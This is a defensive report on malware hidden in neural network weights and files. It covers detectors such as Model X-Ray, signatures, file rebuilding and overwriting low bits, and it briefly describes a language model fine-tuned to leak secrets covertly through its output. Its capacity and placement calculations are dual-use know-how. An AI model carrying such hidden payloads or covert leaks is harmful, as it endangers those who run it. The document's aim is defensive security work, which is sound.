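They first repeated the 2023 experiment on one of the groups of tiny networks. With six training models, the new method roughly matched the old one when the payload filled 18 bits or more. The new method was usually 85% to 100% accurate between 8 and 18 bits, where the old one mostly failed.

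The more relevant tests used well-known image classifiers. Gilkarov and Dubin trained detectors on three architectures, then tested them on others of similar size (up to 10 million weights) and on larger ones (10 to 100 million). They used two network designs to examine the images, and the table gives the accuracy of whichever did better, averaged over clean and infected models.

| Low bits filled | Embedding rate | Unseen networks of similar size | Larger unseen networks |
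|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | about 55–65% | – |
| 3 | 9% | 60% | – |
| 4 | 13% | 70% | – |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | – |
| 6–15 | 19–47% | 100% | 70% or more |
| 16–23 | 50–72% | 100% | 100% |

This is a large improvement on the 2023 detectors because it covers alterations that do not harm the model. According to the abstract, it also succeeds at embedding rates as low as 6% "in some cases". That seems to refer to the result for two bits, which is only slightly better than guessing.

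In these tests each detector looked for the same number of altered bits that it had learned from. A real receiver doesn't know how many bits an attacker has used, or whether there was an attack at all. Gilkarov and Dubin therefore also tested each detector on every number of bits from 1 to 23 and combined the results into a weighted score. If *a*₀ is the accuracy on clean models and *aₓ* the accuracy on models with *x* altered bits, the score is

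½ × (*a*₀ + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₂₃*a*₂₃).

The weights *w* in this formula add up to 1. They fall steadily from 8.3% for one altered bit to 0.4% for 23, so success on the hardest cases, those with the fewest altered bits, counts most toward the score.

The best average score was about 0.85, from detectors trained on models with four altered bits. Half of the score comes from clean models, so a detector that scores 0.85 must pass at least 70% of them, even if it catches every infected model. The true figure may be higher, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

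A false alarm rate of 30% would make the detector unusable for screening. Ali and Case found that about one in 2,100 models on Hugging Face was malicious, and probably almost none of those had anything hidden in the weights. Even if all of them did, a receiver would get about 600 false alarms for each real case.

The perfect scores in the table do not show that false alarms are rare either, because the tests included very few clean models. Going by the paper's lists of networks, there were five in the group of similar-sized models and 14 in the larger group. Gilkarov and Dubin repeated the training 50 times, but this added no new clean models to the test. A detector that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly passing all five. For 14 models, the corresponding rate is 19%. To be reasonably confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%, a receiver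 would have to test about 300 unrelated clean models without a false alarm. Anyone who wants to use Model X-Ray can run that test, since the code is public and clean image classifiers are easy to find.

### The result on MaleficNet

MaleficNet spreads each bit of the payload over many weights, so its traces should differ from those of low-bit substitution. Gilkarov and Dubin tested whether detectors trained only on low-bit substitution could detect it. They recreated 13 infected models (two DenseNet121, four ResNet50 and seven ResNet101) and added one clean model of each architecture. The detector at the top of their results table scored 80%. They conclude that some of their detectors can recognise a very different hiding method.

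The result is weaker than it sounds because 13 of the 16 models were infected, so a program that labeled every model infected would be right 81% of the time.

It is also unclear what the 80% measures. It can't be the share of the 16 models that the detector labelled correctly, because 12 correct answers would give 75% and 13 would give 81%. Gilkarov and Dubin must have averaged over groups of models, but they do not say which groups. If they averaged the accuracies for the three architectures, a detector that always answered "infected" would score 78%, so 80% would be barely better. If they instead averaged the accuracy on clean models and the accuracy on infected ones, that detector would score only 50%. The 80% would then be a large improvement, although the accuracy on clean models would be based on just three models.

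The way they chose the detectors is also a problem. They had trained each of the two designs 50 times for each of 23 numbers of altered bits, which would make 2,300 networks. They discarded those that scored below 60% on the MaleficNet models, then listed the six with the best weighted scores on ordinary low-bit substitution. These six scored between 64% and 80% on the MaleficNet models. With so many candidates and so few test models, some would pass the 60% cutoff by luck. The top detector had also done unusually well on low-bit substitution for a detector of its kind.

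A receiver could not have known beforehand which detector would work on MaleficNet. The design that was better at finding low-bit substitution produced no detectors that worked on MaleficNet, so a receiver who relied on the main results would have chosen the wrong design. A convincing test would use one detector, chosen in advance, on equal numbers of new clean and infected models.

### Payloads of ordinary size

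Nearly all these tests fill every weight in the model, but real malware is usually much smaller than the space available. Wood and Stringer note that the samples hidden with MaleficNet ranged from a few kilobytes to megabytes.

Suppose that an attacker hides 3.1 MB, or 24.8 million bits, in ResNet-101, which has 42.4 million weights of 32 bits. The embedding rate is

24.8 million / (42.4 million × 32) ≈ 1.8%.

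In a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights, the same payload gives

24.8 million / (7 billion × 16) ≈ 0.02%.

The next table compares this payload with a smaller one and with one the size of the Windows trojan that Düzgün found.

| Payload | ResNet-101, 32-bit weights | Seven-billion-weight model, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kB | 0.06% | 0.0007% |
| 3.1 MB | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 11.47 MB | 6.8% | 0.08% |

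Filling one bit of every 32-bit weight gives a rate of 3.1%, the lowest that a test of this kind can reach. A 3.1 MB payload in ResNet-101 has a lower rate, and in the language model the rate is about 80 times lower still.

The payload's placement matters as well as the rate, because a payload can be concentrated in one part of the model. An attacker might put the 3.1 MB in the lowest byte of 3.1 million neighbouring weights and leave the rest alone. Those weights would look like weights from a model with eight filled bits, which Model X-Ray often detects. But they would take up only about 1.8% of the picture, or roughly 180 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 image. Gilkarov and Dubin do not report whether a detector trained on completely filled models would detect such a small patch. Their MaleficNet models carry payloads of realistic size, but that method alters far more weights than the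 payload would otherwise need, and the result is also hard to interpret.

Filled models may also be easier to recognise when researchers fill them by repeating a piece of malware, because the repetition creates regular patterns that a single copy would not have. The scores could therefore overstate how well the detectors would do against a single copy, even at the same number of bits per weight.

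Testing the model in blocks might keep a payload in one place from being diluted by the rest of the weights. For a language model with seven billion weights, blocks of a million weights would make 7,000 separate tests. A 3.1 MB payload in the four lowest bits of each weight would occupy about six of those blocks. But a false alarm rate of 1% per block would produce about 70 false alarms in every clean model. To flag no more than 1% of clean models, the detector would need a false alarm rate of at most about one in 700,000 blocks, assuming that errors in different blocks are independent. None of the detectors described here has been shown to be that reliable. Testing in blocks would also do little against a payload spread thinly over the whole model, and there is a theoretical limit to what any test can find without the original model for comparison.

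### Language models and smaller number formats

Model X-Ray's experiments cover only image classifiers with 32-bit weights. Gilkarov and Dubin leave text models and more compact formats to future work. For 16-bit weights, they suggest making the picture from only the last byte, which holds most of the mantissa in the standard format, but they did not test this. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has only seven mantissa bits, so its last byte also contains part of the exponent.

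Quantised weights would need another approach. A typical 4-bit weight is one of 16 whole numbers that the program multiplies by a shared scale, so it has no mantissa with unimportant digits at the end. A detector would have to learn what clean weights look like in each quantisation format, and GGUF alone supports many.

The only direct evidence on language models comes from *MEASER* (2025), a paper about attacking them. Tan, Li and colleagues infected open language models and tried the 2023 detection method on them. It found nothing, though they give no figures. Gilkarov and Dubin designed that method for tiny image classifiers and needed thousands of examples of each architecture, so its failure is not surprising. The result is a reason not to reuse the old method, but it is weak evidence of how a detector built for language models would perform.

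Tan and colleagues add that extracting features from billions of weights would take too much computing power, but that depends on the features. Reading a 14 GB model from a disk that delivers 2 GB per second takes seven seconds, and a program could count byte values as it reads. Computing gradients, or training a classifier that takes every weight as a separate input, would take far more computing power. Model X-Ray avoids much of this computation by shrinking the picture before passing it to the neural network, but for a model with seven billion weights, each pixel would stand for hundreds of thousands of bytes or more.

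*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) is about a different kind of steganography, in which a language model is fine-tuned to leak secrets through the text it writes. Its detector reads the model's internal activity while the model runs, and recovers the secrets far more accurately from the final layers of a malicious model than from those of the original. A payload stored in the weights need not affect that activity, so there is no reason to expect this detector to find one.

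Wood and Stringer describe another gap, which is that a payload can be stored in the order of a language model's weights without changing their values. A detector that looks for unusual low bits cannot find such a payload.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a detector with measured miss and false alarm rates for payloads of ordinary size in 16-bit or quantised language models. Someone who receives 32-bit image classifiers can use Model X-Ray as an extra warning, and fetch a fresh copy from the original developer if it raises an alarm. For a language model, a "clean" result from any of these detectors is no reason to trust the weights.

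## Comparing with a trusted original, and the limit of detection without one

A receiver who has a trusted copy of a downloaded model can compare the two files, and any difference shows that someone has changed one of them. Without a trusted copy, the receiver depends on statistical differences between clean and infected models, and in some cases there may be none.

### Hashes and signatures

The receiver needs only the trusted copy's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of the file, not the whole copy. Changing one bit of one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. If the hashes match, the files are identical, so nobody has added a payload. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because the publisher may only have corrected the chat template.

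The hash has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control. If the hub shows it on the same page as the model, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature avoids this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A signature on the weights alone would leave the scripts and configuration unprotected. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard format for signing a whole model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any model format. To check a model, the receiver should:

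1. confirm that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher
2. compute the hash of each file and compare it with the list
3. reject any file that is not on the list.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a white paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), this completely removes the risk that a malicious or hacked hub alters the model.

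A valid signature does not show that the model is safe. Mir2k, the account behind two of the infected GGUF models, could have validly signed both. An honest publisher can also sign an infected model if an insider tampers with it between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible. Attackers can steal signing keys too, although certificates that expire soon after use reduce this risk.

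Some tools authenticate files with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Anyone who can check a file can also forge a valid record for a different one, so a valid record does not prove who published the file. An attacker can also present an old record that is still valid. Public-key signatures solve the first problem, but an old signed version still passes unless the receiver checks the version or date.

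### How many publishers sign

Signing used to be extremely rare on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million changes to about 100,000 model repositories in 2023. Publishers had signed only about 1,240 of them, and 296 of the signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97% of files had one. Hugging Face's signatures covered individual changes, not the complete model, and the site did not publish the keys that outsiders would need to check them.

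There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but some large publishers now sign their models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Fewer receivers seem to check signatures, which give no protection unless checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that checking signatures on download is still a manual step, though Red Hat ships a tool that can do it before a model starts.

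### Fine-tuned and quantised models

Many models have no trusted original to match. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, changes many or all of its weights. Comparing the result with the parent model shows thousands or billions of differences, and the receiver cannot tell which came from training and which from a payload. The fine-tuner can supply a hash, but that doesn't help if the fine-tuner is the attacker.

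In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues mapped the 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025. About 30% were declared as derived from another model. Of these, 79% were fine-tuned, 19% were quantised and 2% were merged from several models. The true share of derived models is probably higher, since about a third of the derivations in a sample of 378 popular text models were undeclared. Another 69% of all models had no declared relation to any other, so a receiver would not know what to compare them with.

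The situation is better when measured by downloads, because 82% went to models that others have built on, and many of these come from developers who could publish a hash or signature. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations removed from their starting point. Anyone who uses one has to trust everyone who altered it along the way.

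Some fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works with an unchanged parent model. A receiver can then get the parent from its developer and verify it, which leaves only the adapter unverified.

Quantised models could in principle also be checked by repeating the quantisation, since anyone with the same input, program and settings should get the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation, partly because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler settings.

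They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the popular 4-bit format they tested. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the number format of each tensor, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor and five matched on an Arm processor. They also needed the publisher's calibration data, which guides the rounding, because recomputing it gave a different result.

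An exact match shows that the person who quantised the model added nothing in that step, but the input could already have contained malware. A near match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai estimate that harmless differences between computers can mask changes to about 0.2% of the weights. In a model with seven billion weights, that is 14 million weights, enough for a 1.75 MB payload at one bit per weight.

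A signature on the quantised file does not solve this either, since a dishonest quantiser can sign an altered file. The simplest solution is often for the receiver to download the developer's signed full-precision weights and quantise them. The download is larger, but the receiver no longer has to trust a stranger's conversion.

### Cachin's measure

When there is no original, a detector has to decide whether a model looks more like a clean one or an infected one. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, showed how to measure the best that any detector could do. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that a clean object is exactly *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that an object with hidden data is exactly *x*. The measure is the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two distributions:

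*D* = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂(*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible clean objects. If the distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and *D* is zero. Any test then flags infected models exactly as often as clean ones. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would catch 1% of infected models, which is no better than choosing models at random. More computing power would not help, because there is no difference to find.

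If *D* is small but not zero, a detector can do slightly better than guessing. A detector that never raises a false alarm has a miss rate of at least 2^(−*D*).

| Divergence *D*, in bits | Lowest possible miss rate with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

These are limits on the best possible detector, and a real detector may do much worse. Nobody can calculate *D* for real models, because nobody knows the full distribution of clean weights.

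### Are low bits really random?

An attacker can encrypt a payload before hiding it. Without the key, no practical test can distinguish well-encrypted data from random bits. If the low bits of clean weights were also perfectly random, replacing them with encrypted data would leave no usable trace. With an ordinary cipher, this guarantee is slightly weaker than Cachin's, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could try every key, but no real receiver has that power.

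The low bits of real weights are not always random. For example, if a developer trains a model in bfloat16 and saves it as 32-bit numbers, the last 16 bits of every weight are zero. Encrypted data in those bits would be obvious. Setting weights to exactly zero, or rounding them in some other way, also leaves patterns that a payload would disturb.

In a model trained and stored in 32 bits, the lowest bits of each weight are probably close to random, because they are too small to affect training much. Higher mantissa bits have more structure. This may help explain why Model X-Ray worked better when the payload filled more bits of the weights.

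A detector can find a large payload even if the low bits of clean models are only slightly non-random. Suppose that 51% of those bits are ones, and that each bit is independent of the others. A million clean bits would contain about 510,000 ones, compared with about 500,000 in a million encrypted bits. Chance variation is typically only about 500, so a detector could easily tell them apart.

But if the payload replaced only 10,000 of the million bits, the expected number of ones would fall by 100, well within chance variation, so counting all the bits would reveal almost nothing. Counting them in blocks of 10,000 would help a little, but the infected block would differ from a clean one by only about twice the chance variation, too little to stand out among 100 blocks. This calculation also assumes an analyst knows the 51% figure in advance. In practice, the analyst would have to estimate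 it from other models, which may differ.

### Data in the order of the weights

In September 2026, Wood and Stringer applied Cachin's measure to payloads stored in the order of a language model's weights. They assume the receiver doesn't have the original model, because comparing the order of the weights in the two models would immediately reveal the change.

They also assume that every possible order is equally likely in a clean model. If the attacker's scheme uses a long enough secret key, every order is equally likely in an infected model too, so the divergence is zero and no detector can do better than guessing. As with encrypted low bits, a key of ordinary length gives a slightly weaker guarantee, but the result is the same for any practical test.

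The extractor needs the key. If the extractor comes with the model, a receiver who finds the extractor may also find the key, and could then look for the payload. The limit applies only to tests of the weights themselves.

The receiver has a better chance of detection if the scheme uses no secret key. Wood and Stringer show that their scheme can never produce certain orders. A receiver who knew the scheme could accept only models with one of those orders and be sure that the scheme had not been used on them. In Cachin's terms, the divergence is infinite. But the rule would be impractical, because the scheme leaves fewer than half of the possible orders unused, and the receiver would have to reject more than half of all clean models. An attacker could also avoid the rule by adding a key.

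### Are clean orders equally likely?

Wood and Stringer say only that they know of no bias toward any particular order, and they do not test this. The assumption has good theoretical support when a model is trained from scratch. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, explain that the usual random starting weights and common training methods such as Adam treat all the hidden units in a layer alike. Reordering the units before training would give the same trained network with its units in the new order, so no order is more likely than another.

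An apparently random order of units would be suspicious if the receiver knew that the developer had used a method that makes the order non-random. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a training method that gives each unit a different learning rate according to its position. A developer might also sort the units by importance before removing some to make a smaller model.

Fine-tuned models are a much more common exception, because fine-tuning normally leaves the units in the parent's order. Zhu and colleagues used this to trace which models came from which. Their test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, their tests correctly identified all 69 pairs of related models. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (pieces of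 text), more than a third of the amount used in Llama 2's original training.

This suggests a way to check a fine-tuned model even though its weights don't match its parent's. Zhu and colleagues have another test that recognises related models even after someone has reordered the units. If that test finds that a model comes from a known parent, but its units are in a different order, the receiver has reason to investigate. The cause may be harmless, since some methods for merging models reorder units, and so does one method for disarming models. Zhu and colleagues designed their tests to trace the origin of models, so their results don't show how well this check would find payloads. It would also miss a payload in the low bits, because hiding one there doesn't change the order of the units.

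The assumption of equal likelihood is therefore reasonable for a model trained from scratch, but usually wrong for a fine-tuned model with a known parent. Many attackers would probably start from a popular model, as most developers do. For those attacks, a receiver who can identify the parent has information that the theoretical limit does not account for.

### Looking for a loss of performance

Wood and Stringer suggest that a slight loss of performance might also reveal tampering. Reordering the weights would not change a model's answers if computers calculated with perfect precision, but rounding causes small differences, and they think the original order probably performs best. If they are right, some orders would be more likely than others in a clean model, given the values of its weights.

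A receiver could test this without the original. They would measure the model's performance as it arrived, then again after each of 99 random reorderings. If Wood and Stringer are right, a clean model should nearly always perform best in the order it arrived in. An infected one should do so only about 1% of the time, because its order on arrival is effectively random too.

They did not try such a test, and there are reasons to doubt it would work. Their experiments measured how much a reordered model's predictions differ from the original's, not whether the reordered model's are worse. Different hardware and software can also add the same numbers in a different order and cause similar rounding differences, so the original order may have little or no advantage on the receiver's machine. Most receivers would also not need the test, because anyone able to reorder the model this way could remove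 the payload with a single suitable reordering.

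## Rebuilding the file around the weights

The mildest form of disarming keeps the value of every weight and replaces everything else. A program reads the old file without executing any of it and copies into a new file only what the format's specification permits. The receiver then discards the old file. The model should produce the same outputs as before because its weights are the same.

### Copying what is permitted

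A rebuild starts from an empty file. It leaves out malware stored after the last tensor, even if nobody has noticed it, because no entry in the tensor table points to it. Editing the old file, for example by cutting off extra bytes at the end or deleting a call to a dangerous function, removes only what someone already knows to be bad, so it has the same weakness as a denylist.

The program copies only what the specification allows. For example, the reader described in docs.rs' *gguf-rs-lib 0.3.0* accepts only version 3 of GGUF, a fixed list of value types and number formats, and tensors with one to four dimensions.

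A file can meet the specification and still be harmful, since a poisoned chat template is a valid text entry. The receiver therefore needs a second, shorter list of the entries the model cannot run without, such as its architecture, dimensions and vocabulary. The receiver can remove the description, the author's name and any web addresses. The vocabulary has to stay because the weights only work with the one used in training, but the receiver can compare it with the original developer's copy.

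A rebuild takes little time. Copying a 14 GB model takes about 14 seconds on a disk that reads and writes 2 GB per second. The receiver should check any signature before the rebuild and record the new file's hash afterwards.

### Converting pickle files to safetensors

A safetensors file has no place for instructions, so converting a pickle to safetensors removes any code that would run on loading. The hard part is getting the weights out without running that code. A careful conversion has four steps:

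1. An isolated program reads the pickle with a restricted loader, which permits only the few functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and the containers that hold them.
2. The program compares each tensor's name, number format and dimensions with what the architecture requires, according to the receiver's own copy of the software.
3. It writes the tensors to a new safetensors file and leaves the free-text metadata empty.
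4. A second program, which has never opened the pickle, checks the new file's header and length.

A pickle can store a whole Python object, including the network's architecture. Safetensors stores only the weights, so the receiver needs code for the architecture from a library they trust.

A receiver who converts the weights file but copies the rest of the repository unchanged also copies any malicious script or configuration entry it contains. It is safer to start with an empty folder and add only the files the model needs, one at a time.

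### The 2025 method for pickle and PyTorch files

An ordinary restricted loader gives up on a pickle that asks for a forbidden function. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, tried to recover the harmless parts of such files. (The "moving target" in the title is a separate scheme, in which publishers scramble their own weights. It does not help with a stranger's model.)

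Older restricted loaders check a function when the pickle imports it. Gilkarov and Dubin's loader also checks the function and its arguments when the pickle calls it. It can skip a forbidden call and continue with the rest of the file. The program then writes a new pickle or safetensors file, which the scanner Fickling examines. Importing a Python module can itself run code, so such a tool has to control imports as well as calls.

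Gilkarov and Dubin report a 100% disarm rate. They loaded the files in a virtual machine with few permissions and watched for signs of an attack.

| Files | Number | Attacks blocked | Loaded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean PyTorch models | 129 | – | 129 |
| Malicious pickle files from Hugging Face | 26 | 26 | 9 |
| Malicious PyTorch files from Hugging Face | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Published demonstrations of scanner evasion | 2 | 2 | 2 |

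The new method blocked all 61 malicious files from Hugging Face, but so did two older restricted loaders. Its advantage is that it partly recovered 19 of the files, while the older loaders could not load any.

Gilkarov and Dubin also acknowledge that blocking depends entirely on policy. If the rules forbid a function, the loader does not call it, so the test mainly shows that the rules covered the functions in these files. Their example rules list both permitted and forbidden calls, and they expect to update the rules as new attacks appear. A strict receiver would block every call that is not explicitly permitted. The 61 files are not a random sample of future attacks, and even if they were, a method that let 5% of attacks through would have about a 4% chance of blocking all 61.

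The other 42 malicious files did not load. Only two of the 35 malicious files that Fickling had put in its most severe category loaded, compared with 17 of the remaining 26. This is probably because a pickle uses the result of a call as the object it is building, so if the malicious call stands where the model should be, blocking it leaves no model. The loss hardly matters, since few people would want a model from a file that contained an attack. The test did not measure whether the files that loaded produced usable models.

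The final Fickling scan adds little evidence that the files are safe. All 19 recovered files scored "likely unsafe" after disarming, as ordinary clean PyTorch models do, but eight of them already had that score before disarming.

For a receiver, the most useful result is that all 129 clean models loaded. But most of these were well-known architectures for images, text and sound, and the older loaders also loaded them. Some clean models from less common libraries will probably fail to load, as happened with PickleBall.

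### The GGUF rebuild from the Malspark report

A GGUF file contains no instructions that run on loading, so it is easier to rebuild. The program reads the tensor table, copies each tensor's bytes into a new file, fills the gaps with zeros and stops after the last tensor.

The tool gguf-radar, which Düzgün released with the Malspark report, leaves the weights unchanged and cleans four places where data can be hidden. These are the chat template, the space after the last tensor, and two others that Düzgün reproduced in the lab.

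There is little independent evidence about the tool, and Cornelißen notes that its code had been public only since 27 November. A receiver can still check the main claim by using other software to hash every tensor in the old and new files. Each tensor's hash should be the same in both files, and byte accounting should find no leftover bytes in the new one.

The llama.cpp project includes a script that copies a GGUF file and changes its metadata. According to Debian's *gguf-new-metadata*, a user can supply a chat template from a separate file and name entries to remove. But the script keeps any entries the user doesn't name, so it removes metadata known to be bad rather than copying only what is permitted.

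### Chat templates and custom layers

A rebuild cannot simply drop the chat template. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that developers train conversational models on text in a specific format, and that Gemma 4 and LFM2, for example, mark conversation turns differently. With the wrong markers, a model receives text unlike its training data and may answer badly. One GGUF checker on PyPI, the Python package site, treats a missing template in a chat model as an error.

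Copying the old template is also risky because, as Elliott (2026) stresses in *The Program You Never Read*, the template is a program that runs on every prompt. The receiver should replace it with one from a trusted source, normally the original developer. For anyone who runs a model without rebuilding it, ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends starting the model with a reviewed template from a separate file instead of trusting the embedded one.

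A rebuild can easily replace one template and leave another behind. llama.cpp's *gguf-py* describes support for several named templates besides the default, so a rebuild has to deal with all of them. Elliott notes that outside GGUF, the template may also be in the tokenizer's configuration file.

A fine-tuned model can usually use its parent's template, but the fine-tuner may have trained it on a different format, for instance to let it use new tools. If so, someone has to read the fine-tuner's template and approve it.

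Custom layers are harder to handle because the rebuilt file will not contain the Python code that defines them. The receiver can look for the same architecture in a trusted library, have someone review the publisher's script, or choose another model.

### What is left in the weights

A payload hidden in the values or order of the weights survives rebuilding, because the program copies the weights exactly. But rebuilding removes any extractor that came with the model, without which the payload does nothing.

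That is probably enough for many receivers, since real attacks have so far mostly used the parts that a rebuild replaces. The payload is also of limited use to an attacker who gets an extractor running on an ordinary computer by other means, because they can usually download more malware over the internet instead.

Rebuilding the file is not enough for everyone, because an extractor can arrive in a software package, in an update, through an earlier infection or in a script that someone persuades the user to run. A payload in the weights is then most useful to an attacker on a machine that accepts new models but has little other contact with the outside world. An isolated network in a hospital or a defence company may fit that description. Downloading malware there would be difficult or conspicuous, but the payload has already arrived with the model.

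Organisations that pass models on to others have a similar problem, because they cannot know what is running on their customers' machines. Rebuilding the file also does not stop an insider from smuggling stolen data out in a model's weights. In all of these cases, the receiver or sender has to alter the weights as well.

### Isolating the rebuilding tool

The rebuilding program opens files that an attacker may have designed to break it. In a test published on Hugging Face, a GGUF file declared an array far too long to fit in the file. Version 0.19.0 of the gguf reader for Python did not reject the file and kept running until someone stopped it. The test revealed no way to run code, but if a company processed uploads automatically, a few such files could tie up all its worker processes.

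The program should therefore run in a disposable virtual machine or container with:

- no network connection
- no passwords, access keys or other models
- limits on time, memory and disk space.

The program that rebuilds the file should have read-only access to the original, and its only output should be the new file. If the program crashes or runs out of time, the receiver should reject the model rather than use the original.

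Some attacks might still take over the program, which could then write whatever the attacker wanted into the new file, so a separate program should check the output. This checker can be simple, because it only has to confirm that the file contains the expected tensors and nothing else. If the output passes, the attacker has gained little, because they could have changed only the weights, which they already chose when they published the model.

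The usual model-loading library is a poor choice for opening the original file. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the Transformers library. A repository can include a Python file that customises text generation. The library saves this file to disk before prompting the user to trust it, and leaves it there even if the user declines. It does not run the file without permission, but CERT/CC warns that a later load of a trusted model might use the saved copy. If a receiver opens a model this way and then disarms it, some of the attacker's code may remain on disk outside the rebuilt file. Opening the model on a disposable machine solves this, because everything the library saved is deleted with the machine.

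### When the loader has a flaw

Even a clean file can be unsafe to load if the loading software has a flaw. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) reported another serious flaw in Transformers in June. Researchers at Pluto found that a single entry in a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code during a normal load, even when the user had set the library not to trust code from the repository. The attack worked only if an optional package called kernels was installed, which is common on machines with graphics processors.

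The dangerous entry was in the configuration, so converting the weights to safetensors would not have helped. Writing a new configuration from a short list of permitted entries might have helped, but only if the list left out that entry or restricted its value. A receiver who had never heard of the flaw could easily have copied the entry into the new configuration.

Similar flaws keep appearing. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three in diffusers, another Hugging Face library. They let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Code that gets in through such a flaw could also extract a payload that the rebuild left in the weights.

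Updating the loader promptly closes known flaws, but a fix may not exist yet. When CERT/CC published its warning on 1 September 2026, no patch was available, and it advised users to inspect or clear the folder where the library saves code. Receivers who run models from strangers should therefore isolate the loader too, even when it opens only rebuilt files. A language model that answers questions rarely needs access to the user's passwords, and often needs no internet connection once its files are in place.

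## Overwriting, rounding or retraining the weights

To destroy a payload that survives rebuilding, the receiver has to change the weights without spoiling the model. The simplest way is to overwrite the low bits of the weights, because if an attacker can change them without anyone noticing, the receiver can too.

*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares this with images, where randomising the low bits of every picture destroys hidden messages without visible harm.

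Overwriting is quick and works well against payloads stored in low bits. It is much less reliable against payloads that an attacker has spread over many weights with error correction. Some of these survive even when the receiver rounds every weight to four bits.

### How many low bits a model can lose

Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network to sort malware into ten families. They overwrote more and more of the low bits of each 32-bit weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. All three networks lost little accuracy when about 20 bits were overwritten. One of them, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), lost no accuracy at 24 bits but was badly damaged at 25. It had classified every test example correctly before the overwriting, so the task may have been too easy to show small losses.

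*On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* extends the experiment to ten kinds of model. The weights trained for the malware task could lose between 19 and 27 bits before accuracy fell by 1%. The image classifier InceptionV3 also contained weights from earlier training, which could lose only 14 bits. Accuracy fell by about 1% at 15 bits and steeply at 16.

Accuracy holds steady and then drops suddenly because each extra bit overwritten doubles the possible change to a weight. Overwriting the lowest *k* bits of a 32-bit weight changes it by less than 2^(*k* − 23) times its own size.

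| Low bits overwritten | Largest change, as a share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 14 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.8% |
| 19 | 6% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 23 | 100% |

The right number of bits to overwrite depends on the model. A receiver should measure accuracy before and after overwriting, and overwrite fewer bits if accuracy drops too much.

### Dubin's disarming experiments

Dubin tested this idea in 2023, in the first study of disarming a network's weights. The study used seven well-known image classifiers and a 3.1 MB ransomware program, hidden in 4, 12 or 23 low bits per weight. Dubin then treated clean and infected copies in three ways:

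- replacing all 23 mantissa bits with random ones
- replacing only 1, 5 or 10 bits of each weight with random ones
- quantising the weights to 8 bits.

The table gives the accuracy of the clean models, in percent.

| Model | Untreated | 23 bits replaced | 10 bits replaced | 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 75.84 | 4.35 | 75.84 | 75.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.67 | 6.66 | 74.67 | 74.64 |
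| ResNet-18 | 67.88 | 13.12 | 67.88 | 67.88 |
| Inception | 70.06 | 0.25 | 70.08 | 70.09 |
| MobileNet | 72.03 | 0.12 | 72.03 | 72.02 |
| VGG16 | 69.86 | 52.68 | 69.86 | 69.82 |
| VGG19 | 74.22 | 47.89 | 70.14 | 70.11 |

Replacing all 23 bits made five of the models useless, and Dubin includes this treatment mainly as an illustration. The other two treatments were nearly harmless. Excluding VGG19, no model lost more than 0.04 percentage points.

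Full replacement did less damage to the two VGG models, probably because Dubin applied it only to convolutional layers, which hold about 15% or less of those models' weights. A payload in the other layers would survive, which would be a serious gap in a real defence. A receiver should treat every layer that could hold a payload.

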